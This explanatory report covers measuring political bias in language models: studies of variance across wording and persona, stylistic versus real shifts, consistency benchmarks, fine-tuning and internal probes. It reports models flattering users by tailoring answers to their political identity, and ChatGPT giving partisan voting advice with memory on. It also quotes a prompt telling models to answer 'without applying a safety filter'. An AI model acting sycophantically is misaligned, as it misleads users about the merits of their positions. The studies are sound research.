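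When a prompt included both the user's political identity and an argument for a position, the average shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, less than the 6.6 to 10.5 points obtained by adding their separate effects. When the two conflicted, identity sometimes had the stronger effect. Kimi and GPT-OSS 120B moved almost 7 points to the right when a user described as a "Committed Conservative" argued for a left-wing position, so such a user would receive a reply aimed at their group rather than at their argument.

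Such a shift may be hard for the user to notice. The judges found that 18 percent of baseline responses treated one position as the only defensible one. That share rose to 38 percent after a stated opinion but only to 30 percent after an identity description.

Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models political roles of their own. The role strongly influenced which side the responses took, but it explained at most 1.3 percent of the variation in how far they moved from the baseline. An instruction to be a centrist would therefore change the starting point but do little to protect against sycophancy.

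The exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain. The judges' scores correlated at 0.63 with human ratings on a sample of 100 responses to prompts with both signals. The prompts also explicitly asked for an opinion and included the user's profile, which makes the model more likely to adapt to the user than in an ordinary chat.

### Political answers in people's own accounts

In the last days before the November 2026 US midterm elections, researchers at Princeton measured personalization in real ChatGPT accounts (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). The 160 participants, ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, installed a browser extension that sent election questions through their own accounts, asking each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. They had stated their party and voting intentions in a survey, which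 the researchers did not share with ChatGPT.

Two models from different companies rated the partisan slant of each answer from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican), with no indication of which answers had used memory. Because ChatGPT's answers vary even under the same setting, the researchers compared the gap between answers with and without memory to the gap between two answers under the same setting. The gap between answers with and without memory was larger by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

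With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own side on average. That is far less than in the laboratory studies, which stated the user's politics outright. One possible reason is that many people's stored conversations contain few political clues. The comparison could also miss part of the effect, since ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even when memory is off.

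The average change can be small even when the changes for a few people are large. One Democrat in Michigan asked whom to vote for and named protecting democracy as the most important issue. The answer was rated 0 without memory and −3 with memory, when it recommended the Democratic candidate. The judges found only two such recommendations among 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. In other answers, the slant seemed to come from what they emphasised, while their tone and sources hardly differed. The researchers describe these results as preliminary and are preparing further audits.

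## Dividing the variation among chance, wording and persona

To find out whether memory had changed ChatGPT's answers, the Princeton researchers first had to know how much two answers differ when nothing has changed. Any comparison of political scores needs the same baseline. A model's score can vary between tests because of random sampling, the prompt's wording and layout, or the persona. The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, gives the size of each contribution.

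### The law of total variance

Let $C$ be a model's score on one axis and $s$ a prompt configuration, which is one particular combination of wording, language, option order, answer labels and persona text. Then:

$$\text{Var}(C) = \mathbb{E}_s[\text{Var}(C \mid s)] + \text{Var}_s(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s])$$

The term $\mathbb{E}_s[\text{Var}(C \mid s)]$ is the average variance within a configuration, or how much the score would vary if the researcher kept repeating one prompt. Debevc and colleagues call this response entropy. The term $\text{Var}_s(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s])$ is the variance of the average scores between configurations.

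Suppose a researcher uses two wordings equally often. Under wording A, a model's economic score averages −4 with a variance of 1. Under wording B, it averages −2 with a variance of 2. The average variance within a wording is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. The two averages each lie one point from their midpoint of −3, so the variance between wordings is 1. The total variance is 2.5, of which 60 percent comes from chance and 40 percent from wording.

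Variances add up but standard deviations do not, so here standard deviations of 1.22 points for chance and 1.00 for wording give a total of 1.58 rather than 2.22. Debevc and colleagues publish their results as standard deviations, which are easier to read because they are in compass points, but a reader has to square them before adding them.

The division shows which kind of repetition is worth paying for. If a large pool of wordings has the same two variances, and a researcher averages $K$ wordings with $R$ runs of each, the error variance of the average is:

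$$\frac{1.0}{K} + \frac{1.5}{KR}$$

Each design in the table uses 100 runs.

| Design | Error variance | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 runs | 1.015 | ±2.0 points |
| 10 wordings, 10 runs each | 0.115 | ±0.7 points |
| 100 wordings, 1 run each | 0.025 | ±0.3 points |

Repeating one wording 100 times nearly eliminates chance variation from the result but leaves the whole effect of that wording. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, similarly says that agreement between repeated runs supports conclusions only about the prompt and model used.

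A single run per wording gives the most precise average, but the researcher can no longer separate chance from wording. The 100 scores would have a variance of about 2.5, and the researcher could not tell from them that 1.5 of it comes from chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to benchmarks scored by language models, therefore uses three runs per combination. Even with ten runs per wording, chance adds some variance to the observed averages, 0.15 in this example, which the researcher should subtract before reporting the effect of wording. Neither the repeated runs nor the subtraction is necessary when the token probabilities are available, because they give the average and the variance for each configuration directly.

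Varying the persona adds a third part to the variance. Suppose that under a conservative persona the model averages +3 with wording A and +5 with wording B, and the variance within each wording stays the same. The persona averages are −3 and +4, so the variance between personas is 12.25. Wording still contributes 1.0 and chance 1.5, for a total of 14.75.

Wording and persona can also interact. If the conservative persona had scored +5 with wording A and +3 with wording B, each wording would average +0.5 across the two conditions. Wording would then seem to have no effect, even though it moves the score by two points in each condition. Debevc and colleagues therefore calculated the effects of wording separately for each persona.

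### Three hundred configurations

Their study, from September 2026, tested four sizes of Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion parameters) and four of Qwen 3 (4 to 32 billion) on the Political Compass Test. Each model answered without a persona, as a centrist, and as a representative of each of the four quadrants. The study also ran every model at three levels of numerical precision, since people often compress models to save memory.

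Eight features of the prompt varied:

- the language (14 options),
- an introductory text, such as the test's own disclaimer, or none (6),
- the wording of the instruction (5),
- whether the question or the options came first (2),
- the answer labels, such as "A" or "1" (4),
- the order of the options and labels (4),
- a short or a long persona description (2),
- the wording of that description (5).

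The four orders were the original, one with the answer texts reversed, one with the labels reversed, and one with both reversed. Reversing the texts and labels separately lets researchers average out preferences for the first position and for the label "A".

Together these features allow 134,400 combinations, too many to test, so the researchers used Latin hypercube sampling to draw 300 for each model, precision level and persona. This method uses each feature's options about equally often and combines them at random with those of the other features. Each language therefore appeared about 21 times in every sample of 300, and each set of answer labels about 75 times. With ordinary random sampling, one language could easily have appeared 12 times and another 30.

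The sample covers each feature evenly but contains only about 0.2 percent of the combinations. That is enough to estimate how much language matters on average, but not to tell reliably whether, say, a particular instruction has an unusual effect in Persian with numbered options. Any such effects are counted in the residual, the variance that the separate features do not explain.

The scoring took only about 40 hours on one graphics processor because the researchers read the scores from the token probabilities without having the models write anything. A later experiment in which the models wrote out their answers took about 672 hours.

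### How far each factor moves the score

Language was one of the strongest influences, often shifting scores by 0.5 to 0.8 compass points. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved the scores about as much as French and German did, so the size of the shift did not follow how much training text a language is likely to have. The shifts rarely changed the order of the personas. A model playing a left-libertarian stayed closer to that quadrant than to the opposite one in every language.

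The table compares the language effect with other changes the study measured. Negative numbers mean a move to the left or towards the libertarian end. The language figure shows the typical size of the effect but not its direction, and the last row gives the positions one model reached.

| Change | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Language | often 0.5 to 0.8 | often 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Instruction to accept each statement's premise | −0.01 to +0.81 | +0.59 to +3.12 |
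| Writing an ordinary answer before choosing | −0.65 | −0.72 |
| Writing an answer in reasoning mode before choosing | −1.91 | −1.54 |
| Marxist or laissez-faire persona, Gemma 3 12B | −7.42 or +6.94, from −2.73 | not applicable |

One of the introductory texts told the model to accept the premise "without applying a safety filter". In the experiment with written answers, this instruction raised agreement with the Compass's statement about racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps when the model had no persona, on a scale where three steps separate "strongly disagree" from "strongly agree". It also raised agreement with the statement about astrology by 1.20 steps. A general tendency to agree explains both increases better than a political shift does.

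The other features had smaller or less regular effects. Putting the options before the question always mattered less than language. Reminding the models that the questions came from a political test moved most scores slightly towards the centre. Long persona descriptions moved the larger models further from the centre on the economic axis than short labels did, but made no difference in models below 8 billion parameters. Numerical precision had the weakest effect.

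Nearly all these effects were statistically significant in the seven larger models, which is unsurprising with 5,400 configurations per model. In Gemma 3 1B, neither the introductory text nor the persona wording had a significant effect. But this model favoured each political side in half of its answers under every persona, so it had almost no political signal for the wording to change. Low sensitivity to wording is therefore not enough to show that a model has stable views.

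### Writing an answer before choosing

The shifts for written answers in the table rest on only 12 exactly matching configurations per model. Debevc and colleagues tested written answers on a new sample of 300 configurations per model and persona, all in English. They had drawn the two samples independently, each from more than 100,000 combinations, so few configurations appeared in both.

The two shifts for ordinary chat answers are statistically significant if every matched pair counts as an independent observation. But pairs from the same model resemble one another, and there are only eight models. When the researchers resampled whole models instead of pairs, the intervals for both shifts reached zero.

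The shifts were larger when models reasoned at length before answering, at 1.91 points to the left and 1.54 towards the libertarian end. Only the Qwen models can switch reasoning on and off, so the researchers could compare the two modes directly in those models, across many more matching configurations. Reasoning moved their economic score only 0.33 points to the left (95 percent interval 0.18 to 0.56). Their social score moved by 0.20 points, with an interval that included zero. Most of the apparent difference between reasoning and ordinary chat in the smaller comparison therefore probably comes from which models and prompts it happened to include.

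Reasoning also made the scores less dependent on the configuration. On the social axis, their standard deviation was smaller with reasoning in all 24 combinations of model and persona, typically 56 percent of its value without reasoning. But reasoning moved the position as well, so the scores with reasoning are not simply more precise measurements of the same position. The two modes ran at slightly different temperatures and with different length limits, so reasoning may not be the only cause of these differences.

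The models also wrote only one text per prompt, so chance variation between texts counts as an effect of the configuration. Debevc and colleagues call for more samples per prompt to separate the two.

### Why temperature zero looks more stable than it is

Many researchers run models at temperature zero so that repeated tests give the same result. A hypothetical example with one statement and two wordings can show how this affects the variance. At a temperature of 1, the model has a 0.55 probability of agreeing with the statement under wording A and a 0.45 probability under wording B. Agreeing scores +1 and disagreeing scores −1.

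| Temperature | Probability of agreeing, A and B | Variance from chance | Variance from wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Lowering the temperature never reduces the total variation, and it turns a slight difference between the wordings into a complete reversal. At temperature zero, a researcher who repeats wording A 100 times will record 100 agreements and may conclude that the model firmly supports the policy, while a colleague who repeats wording B 100 times will record 100 disagreements.

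Debevc and colleagues found much the same on the full test. They recalculated the scores of the four largest models at temperatures from 0 to 2, and the combined variation from chance and configuration stayed roughly flat. As the temperature rose, the share from chance grew and the share from configuration shrank. This shift was large in the Qwen models and slight in the Gemma models.

Aldahoul and colleagues reported a median agreement above 0.95 between repeated runs at temperature zero. Such high agreement shows that the software is consistent, but it can't show that the model's position is stable, because every run uses the same wording.

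Temperature can also change the average score. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.40, "disagree" 0.35 and "strongly disagree" 0.25, scored +1, −1 and −2. The expected score is −0.45, and the model disagrees 60 percent of the time. At temperature zero it always picks "agree", for a score of +1. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports such shifts in expected answers. It also reports that lowering the temperature made simulated survey answers match real ones less well under every prompting method tested.

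This is compatible with Kamal and colleagues' finding that temperature hardly changes Compass scores. Shifts on single statements can cancel out across the test's 62 statements, and the average can stay the same even when the sources of variation change.

Debevc and colleagues recommend a temperature of 1, partly because they say it maximises the difference between personas, but in their own results that difference grew steadily as the temperature fell. A better reason is that a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a slight preference still looks slight.

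### Over 90 percent or under 3 percent

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much the choice of model matters. Sakhawat and colleagues attribute more than 90 percent of the variance in most of their political scores to differences between models, while Bućan and colleagues attribute less than 3 percent.

Sakhawat and colleagues gave seven models three questionnaires: the Political Compass Test, 8values and SapplyValues. They calculated the shares of variance separately for each axis of each questionnaire. Each calculation compared the models across ten versions of one line of the prompt, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "What is your view on the following proposition". The questionnaire statements, the other instructions and the answer format stayed the same, and no prompt included a persona. On the Political Compass Test, the wording of that line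 explained around 1 percent of the variance or less.

Ten lines that mean nearly the same thing cannot produce much variance. The standard deviation of a model's economic score across the ten lines ranged from 0.12 to 0.40 points, while the models' averages ranged from −6.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to +3.0 for Grok 4.1 Fast. The variance between models also depends on which models are included. Without Grok, the variance between the models' economic averages would fall by more than four-fifths, from 8.4 to 1.5, but the model share would fall only from about 99 to 96 percent.

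Even the small effect of changing the line may be mostly chance. Each model answered each version once, at a temperature of 0.7. In a separate part of the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash took the Compass ten times with the same prompt, which lacked the line. Its economic score had a standard deviation of 0.72 points, about three times its spread across the ten versions (0.23). Its average was about a point further right without the line than with it. Either having the line matters more than its wording, or the model behind the service changed between the two rounds of tests.

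The authority axis of SapplyValues is the exception to the 90 percent pattern. On that axis, the model explained 73 percent of the variation and the line 1 percent. The remaining quarter could be chance or models reacting differently to particular lines, but one run per version is not enough to separate the two.

Bućan and colleagues instead kept the question wording fixed and varied the persona from mild to hardline. Such personas produce a very large variance, so the differences between models make up a smaller share of the total.

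An example reproduces both results. Two models have baseline scores of −1 and +1, so the variance between them is 1. Chance adds 0.05 to the variance, and each prompt shifts both models' scores by the same amount.

| Prompts in the study | Variance from prompts | Model share |
|---|---|---|
| Synonymous instructions | 0.02 | 93% |
| Personas that move scores 1 point left or right | 1 | 49% |
| Personas that move scores 7 points left or right | 49 | 2% |

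The models are equally far apart in every row. A variance share therefore depends on the prompts as well as the models, and researchers can make it almost as large or small as they like by choosing the prompts. Effects in compass points are easier to compare across studies, because adding stronger personas does not change the distance between two models' baselines.

The share of the variation that matters depends on the decision. A newspaper choosing a model for an election guide, with one fixed set of instructions, should care about the differences between models. A company that lets its customers write their own instructions should care more about how far personas can shift the answers of the model it already uses. It should also test that specific model, since the same persona can affect models differently.

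### A procedure for measuring a position

These results suggest the following procedure for a study that intends to say where a model stands.

1. **Fix the target use.** Decide which claim the study should support: for example, how a model answers Czech voters who have said nothing about themselves. This determines the language, the answer format, the temperature and the personas. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* stresses that deciding which prompts count as acceptable is a substantive decision, not a technical one. For a Czech service, differences between Czech and Persian are irrelevant. For a claim about the model in general, they are part of the uncertainty.

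The claim also determines which errors matter. If a wording moves every model one point to the left, their ranking stays correct, but every reported position is off by a point.

2. **Sample configurations.** Draw instructions, paraphrases, option orders and labels from the range that the target use allows, with each option appearing about equally often. Include reversed statements to detect yes-saying. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires that all prompt variants measure the same thing and keep the task and answer format constant. By that standard, the instruction to accept each premise does not belong in the pool, because it changes the task. It is better to test it separately and report how far it moves the score.

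3. **Cross the configurations with the personas.** Give every persona, and the baseline, the same set of configurations. The effect of a persona is then a difference between otherwise identical prompts, and the study avoids ending up with only 12 matches per model. If the token probabilities are hidden or the model writes text, repeat each combination several times.

4. **Log missing answers.** Record refusals, unreadable answers and technical failures separately, for each persona and each side. The software that Bućan and colleagues first used silently recorded unreadable answers as neutral, which makes a model look more moderate than it is. They corrected it to leave such answers out of the score and retried each failed prompt once in identical form. Only ten answers in the main data were still missing afterwards, and the correction moved no main result by more than about 0.12 points on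 a 100-point scale. In a study with more refusals, the same mistake could create an apparent centrist.

5. **Report a mean, an interval and each variance component.** To calculate the interval, resample whole configurations instead of single answers, because all the answers within a configuration share its wording. Give chance, wording, persona and their interactions separately, in points as well as in shares. More runs and more wordings reduce the error from chance and wording. As *Hidden Measurement Error* points out, they do not reduce the effect of choices that stay fixed throughout a study, such as the temperature or the scoring method. Those need a second analysis with a different choice.

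If the model in the first example were tested with ten wordings from the same pool instead of two, and ten runs of each, the report might give an economic score of −3.0 with a 95 percent interval from −3.7 to −2.3, and standard deviations of 1.2 points for chance and 1.0 for wording. The interval describes the average over many prompts. Someone who gives the model the questionnaire once, in one wording, should expect a score anywhere from about −6 to 0.

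## Telling a change of style from a change of answer

Even a precisely measured shift in a score can have two different causes. If a persona moves a model's economic score from −3 to −1, the model may have switched sides on several questions, or it may have stayed on the same side of every question but answered more mildly.

Stylistic adaptation is a change in tone, vocabulary, emphasis or intensity that leaves the model's side unchanged. A real shift in answers is a change of side that persists when researchers reword and reverse the questions. Many cases are mixed. A persona can make a model milder on most questions and change its side on a few. It can also move a model from a neutral answer to one side, which adds a stance without reversing one. Some changes of side appear under only one wording of a question, so they are neither stylistic adaptation nor a real shift.

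### Ten answers under two personas

Suppose a model with no persona strongly agrees with ten left-wing statements. A diplomat persona changes every answer to "agree". A conservative persona leaves six answers unchanged, but changes two to "disagree" and two to "strongly disagree". If a researcher scores the options from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 3 for "strongly agree", both personas lower the average from 3 to 2.

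Direction and extremeness tell the two personas apart. Direction here is the share of answers that favour a chosen reference side, in this case the left. Extremeness, as before, is the share that use an outer option. For $n$ statements:

$$\text{direction} = \frac{n_{\text{reference side}}}{n} \qquad \text{extremeness} = \frac{n_{\text{outer options}}}{n}$$

| Condition | Average score | Direction | Extremeness |
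|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Diplomat | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Conservative | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The diplomat persona changed only the intensity of the answers. The conservative persona moved four answers to the opposite side and also softened two of those four, so its effect combines a change of answer with a change of style.

Direction is a net figure, so it would stay the same if a persona moved two answers from left to right and two others from right to left. A study should therefore also report the share of statements on which the persona's answer is on a different side from the baseline answer. This share is 0 for the diplomat and 0.4 for the conservative.

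### Sides and intensity in Gemma and Qwen

Debevc and colleagues calculated both measures for their eight models, using the most probable answer to each Compass proposition. That answer is the same at any temperature, and changing the numerical precision moved the results by at most 0.05. However, neither measure registers a change in certainty. If a model's probability of choosing "agree" falls from 0.95 to 0.55, its most probable answer is still "agree".

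A model that ignores the content scores 0.50 on direction. The items on the social axis are unbalanced, so a model that always gave the same answer could have scored 0.72 there. To correct for this, the researchers calculated the share separately for the two groups of items and averaged the results.

The table shows results for Gemma 3 27B. The reference side is the libertarian left when the model has no persona or a centrist one. For the other personas, it is the persona's own side.

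| Condition | Direction: economic | Social | Extremeness: economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Centrist | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Libertarian left | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Authoritarian left | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Authoritarian right | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The centrist persona mostly changed the style of Gemma's answers. Extremeness on economic items fell from 0.61 to 0.21, while direction fell by only 0.07, a net change of about one item in 18. The pattern is even clearer for Qwen 3 14B, whose extremeness on the economic axis fell from 0.74 to 0.53 while its direction stayed at 0.65. The Compass has no neutral option, so a centrist can either give mild answers or mix left-wing and right-wing ones. Gemma mostly gave mild answers, which would move an average score towards the centre even though it still took the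 left-wing side on nearly two-thirds of the economic items.

When given the authoritarian-left persona, seven of the eight models took the left-wing side on 74 percent of economic items but the authoritarian side on only 48 percent of social ones. These figures leave out the smallest Gemma, which shows no political signal. Debevc and colleagues conclude that models follow the "left" half of this persona but usually not the "authoritarian" half.

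That conclusion describes where the answers ended up, but the persona moved them by similar amounts on both axes. Without a persona, the same seven models took the left-wing side on an average of 62 percent of economic items and the authoritarian side on 37 percent of social items. The persona shifted these shares by about 12 and 11 points, respectively. The social answers stopped near an even split largely because they had started on the libertarian side. The starting point doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the authoritarian-right persona raised the authoritarian share by about 29 points, to 67 percent.

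Refusals do not explain the weaker effect, since a search found refusal phrases in only 0.04 percent of the written explanations on social items. The models sometimes used the persona's vocabulary to defend a libertarian answer. Gemma 3 27B appealed to socialist equality and class solidarity to reject a statement about racial superiority, and Gemma 3 12B cited poverty and inequality to reject putting punishment before rehabilitation. The models could have adapted only their style, but they could also have portrayed the persona accurately, because a left-wing authoritarian may well reject racial superiority. In that case, the scoring key is wrong to count the rejection as libertarian.

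### Tests that rule out other explanations

Direction and extremeness describe a change without explaining it. Each of the following tests removes one explanation other than a real shift.

| Test | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Reversed questions | The persona only makes the model agree more, or less |
| A neutral persona of the same length | Any long instruction would have had this effect |
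| Stance labels assigned without sight of the tone | The judge mistook forceful writing for a different stance |
| Topics the persona text does not mention | The model copied its positions from the persona text |
| Another task | The change is confined to questionnaires |

In the ten-statement example, the conservative persona might just have made the model less likely to agree with any statement. To check, the researcher could rewrite the four statements on which the model's answer changed so that agreeing is the right-wing position. A model that had shifted to the right would agree with the rewritten statements. Most of the models that Bianchi and colleagues tested failed a similar reversal test.

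An instruction that makes a model agree more often can also appear to make it follow personas better. When Debevc and colleagues told models to accept each statement's premise, the written answers moved clearly closer to the persona's target in 18 of 48 combinations of model and persona, and clearly further away in 15. Following a persona requires agreeing with some statements and disagreeing with others, so a general increase in agreement moves answers closer to the target for some personas and further away for others. A study that tested only one persona could easily have recorded an improvement.

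The neutral persona, for example a second-person description of someone's daily routine, should match the political one in length and form. Bućan and colleagues ran such a control on one of their seven models, and it had only a small effect. A one-line label such as "You are a conservative" needs no control for length, and it names no policies, so the model has no positions to copy.

To hide the tone from the judge who labels stance, one person or model can first reduce each text to a plain sentence stating what it supports. A second judge then labels the stance from that sentence alone, and a third rates the tone of the full text. The judges in the Princeton audit did not know which answers had used memory, but they did see the tone. Work by Debevc and colleagues suggests that stance is probably easier to label than tone. They found that automated judges agreed on the broad stance of an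 explanation but not on how direct it was or how faithful it was to the persona.

### Hate speech and sentiment under a persona

Debevc and colleagues also tested whether political personas affect tasks that don't require a political opinion. In the first task, the models decided whether a text was hate speech against a given group. The 13,320 texts were split evenly between hate speech and other texts, and evenly across ten groups, including women, Muslims, Jews, Christians and white people.

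Across political roles and their wordings, the average probability of a "hate" label had a standard deviation of at most 0.13. That is enough to change the label of a borderline text, but it is modest given that the personas moved the larger models across much of the Compass. In most models, the wording of the instruction had a similar effect, 0.06 to 0.10.

However, these figures pool all ten groups, which could hide the kind of effect one would expect from a political shift. If a right-wing persona made a model stricter about attacks on Christians and more lenient about attacks on Muslims, the two changes would cancel out in the average. Even without a persona, accuracy varied by group. The probability that a model ranked a hateful text above a harmless one averaged 0.69 for texts about LGBTQ+ people and 0.57 for texts about women. Comparing the personas group by group would show whether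 they change that pattern.

In the second task, the models judged whether each of 30 debate topics expressed a positive or negative attitude towards its subject. The table shows how much the personas changed accuracy compared with no persona.

| Persona group | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Centrist | −2.6 |
| Authoritarian | −9.3 |
| Left | −9.9 |
| Right | −11.1 |
| Libertarian | −11.7 |

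Left-wing and right-wing personas reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, which suggests that a strong role interferes with the task at least as much as it biases the models' judgement. Authoritarian personas lost less accuracy than libertarian ones on political and economic topics, while results on social topics were mixed. These differences are uncertain because there were only 30 topics, five of them economic. Testing a vivid non-political role, such as a ship's captain, would show how much a strong role reduces accuracy regardless of its politics.

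### When the style itself favours a side

A change in style can still be politically slanted. Two articles can support the same policy, one in a subordinate clause and the other with a moving story about the people the policy helps.

Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, measured stance and presentation separately. Eleven open models of the time each wrote 1,000 headlines on each of 14 topics. For the ten policy topics, the researchers also had each model write headlines for and against. They estimated its stance by measuring whether its ordinary headlines were closer in meaning to the "for" set or the "against" set. If $d_{\text{pro}}$ and $d_{\text{opp}}$ are the average distances to the two sets, the intensity of the stance is:

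$$\text{intensity} = |d_{\text{pro}} - d_{\text{opp}}|$$

Only 12 of the 110 combinations of model and topic were neutral. Llama 2 7B and 13B both supported same-sex marriage, with intensities of 3.3 and 23 percent respectively. The 13B model mentioned legalisation in 32 percent of its headlines on the topic, and the 7B model in 15 percent. Recording only which side each model took would have missed these differences.

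The gap in intensity may partly reflect the method, which compares each model with its own headlines. If a model's "for" and "against" headlines are similar, its ordinary headlines can't be much closer to one set than to the other, so its intensity will be low whatever its stance.

Bang and colleagues also examined which people and institutions the headlines mentioned, and whether they did so favourably. Llama 2 7B mentioned the Supreme Court nearly twice as often as the average model when writing about same-sex marriage. Several models that opposed the death penalty often cited Pope Francis. Such choices could change a reader's impression of who supports a policy, even if every headline were accurate.

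Emphasis can also slant a text when the prompt supplies both sides. *Fair or Framed?* examined 10,850 news articles by seven models and found that neutral articles were rare even when the prompt contained a balanced set of opinions. When the opinions were unbalanced, the models amplified their preferred view if it was in the minority and otherwise followed the majority.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* looks for unequal treatment by comparing answers to paired requests. Its 50 pairs match subjects from opposite sides of American politics, such as socialism with capitalism and Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. The models had to argue both for and against each subject. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated two religions differently without stating a political position in either answer. Asked to criticise Christianity, it listed ten harms. Asked to criticise Islam, it declined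 to make "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and blamed particular laws, movements and interpretations.

The study gives two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, a judge reads both answers together and looks for 38 techniques, such as citing only convenient facts or demanding stronger proof from one side. For Helpfulness Consistency, a judge rates each answer separately as helpful, partially helpful or unhelpful.

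| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Either score can mislead by itself. A model that hedges every answer will score well on sentiment because it sounds equally cautious about both sides, but its answers will be of little help. A model can also score well on helpfulness by enthusiastically arguing whatever the prompt requests, even if it uses loaded language for one side and measured language for the other. Anthropic's published instruction for even-handedness raised Claude's sentiment score and lowered its helpfulness score by about the same amount.

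Despite its name, Helpfulness Consistency measures average helpfulness. A model would score 75 percent whether it helped one side fully and the other only partially, or gave both sides the same mixture of full and partial help. Reporting the average for each side would distinguish these cases. The sentiment score also does not show which side a model favours.

A model can pass a test of equal willingness to help and still often fail a stricter test of equal tone. In the same study, GPT-5.5 scored 90 percent on Anthropic's paired test of even-handedness but 38 percent for sentiment, though the two percentages come from different scales and are not directly comparable.

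### Training as a comparison for lasting change

A persona affects a model only while its text is in the prompt. Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) changes the model itself, so researchers can use it to compare a persona's effects with a lasting political change.

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. They trained one version on right-leaning answers and another on left-leaning ones, all written in dry academic prose that mentioned no parties or politicians. Both versions then shifted in the matching direction on topics absent from the training data, including criminal justice and the environment. Their accuracy on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

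The researchers compared training with prompting. They gave the original model five of the training examples in its system prompt and measured how far its answers moved. If $\bar{s}$ is the average political score of a model's answers:

$$\Delta_{\text{trained}} = \bar{s}_{\text{trained}} - \bar{s}_{\text{original}} \qquad \Delta_{\text{prompted}} = \bar{s}_{\text{prompted}} - \bar{s}_{\text{original}}$$

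Amplification is the study's term for the amount by which the first shift exceeds the second. Prompting moved the answers in the same direction as training, but not nearly as far. The comparison somewhat favours training, because the trained model learned from 200 examples in four passes, while the prompted model was given only five. Still, the shared direction suggests that a few examples in a prompt draw on the same associations that training strengthens.

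Training on right-wing economics also made the model's answers more extreme, on questions probing hard-left views as well as those probing hard-right views. A judge scored replies to these provocative questions from 0 (no extreme content) to 1. After training, the score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on the hard-right questions and from 0.11 to 0.31 on the hard-left ones. The score does not record which side a reply favors, so it cannot show whether the model endorsed left-wing extremes or gave extreme right-wing replies to the hard-left questions.

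In another experiment, researchers took scientifically accurate answers about food safety and changed only their tone, rewriting them in the voice of a wellness magazine, with talk of "pure" and "compromised" food. After training on the rewritten answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.58 for pushing back against users who described dangerous delusions, down from 0.74. Training on food safety in any style might account for part of the drop, so the fairest comparison is with a model trained on the plainly worded answers. But if tone accounts for most of it, teaching a model a style can also change its answers.

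Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of such spillover inside four open models. For each of six topics, they trained a left-wing and a right-wing version of a model and recorded which neurons (the model's smallest computing units) behaved differently in the two. About 4 percent of neurons, the general ones, differed on all six topics, and a further 0.65 percent differed on particular topics. Copying the activity of the general neurons from a right-wing version into the original model moved its answers to the right on every topic, while copying the activity of the topic-specific neurons mainly affected answers on their own topic.

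Freezing the general neurons during training reduced the spillover to other topics by an average of 20 percent. Most of the spillover remained, so these neurons are probably only part of the mechanism.

A lasting change in a model's positions may not be a firm one. The right-leaning models that Kabir and colleagues trained still changed sides on 42 percent of topics when shown an opposing argument. A useful test would give a prompted and a fine-tuned version of the same model the same reversed statements, new topics and counter-arguments. If the prompted version's positions were as stable as the fine-tuned version's, it would be hard to call its answers superficial merely because they came from a prompt.

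### Political directions inside the model

Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity before it writes anything. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three open models to write a statement as each of 552 American politicians, and recorded the activity of every attention head. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of them.

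For each head, the researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts a politician's ideology from the head's activity. The ideology scores came from votes in Congress and ran from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). If $x$ is the list of numbers describing a head's activity, the probe learns a weight for each number, and the weights $\theta$ define a direction:

$$\hat{y} = \theta^{\top} x$$

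Some heads, mostly in the middle layers, predicted the scores of politicians whom the probe had not seen in training. More complex probes did no better. The same probes also predicted the political slant of news outlets when the models wrote in the style of those outlets, so they had learned more than politicians' names. When the researchers shifted the heads' activity along the directions the probes had learned, the models' text became more liberal or more conservative.

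This shows that the models represent political perspective internally and use it when they write, but not that they hold the perspective themselves. The prompts asked them to write as particular politicians, and a model has to represent a senator's politics to imitate the senator.

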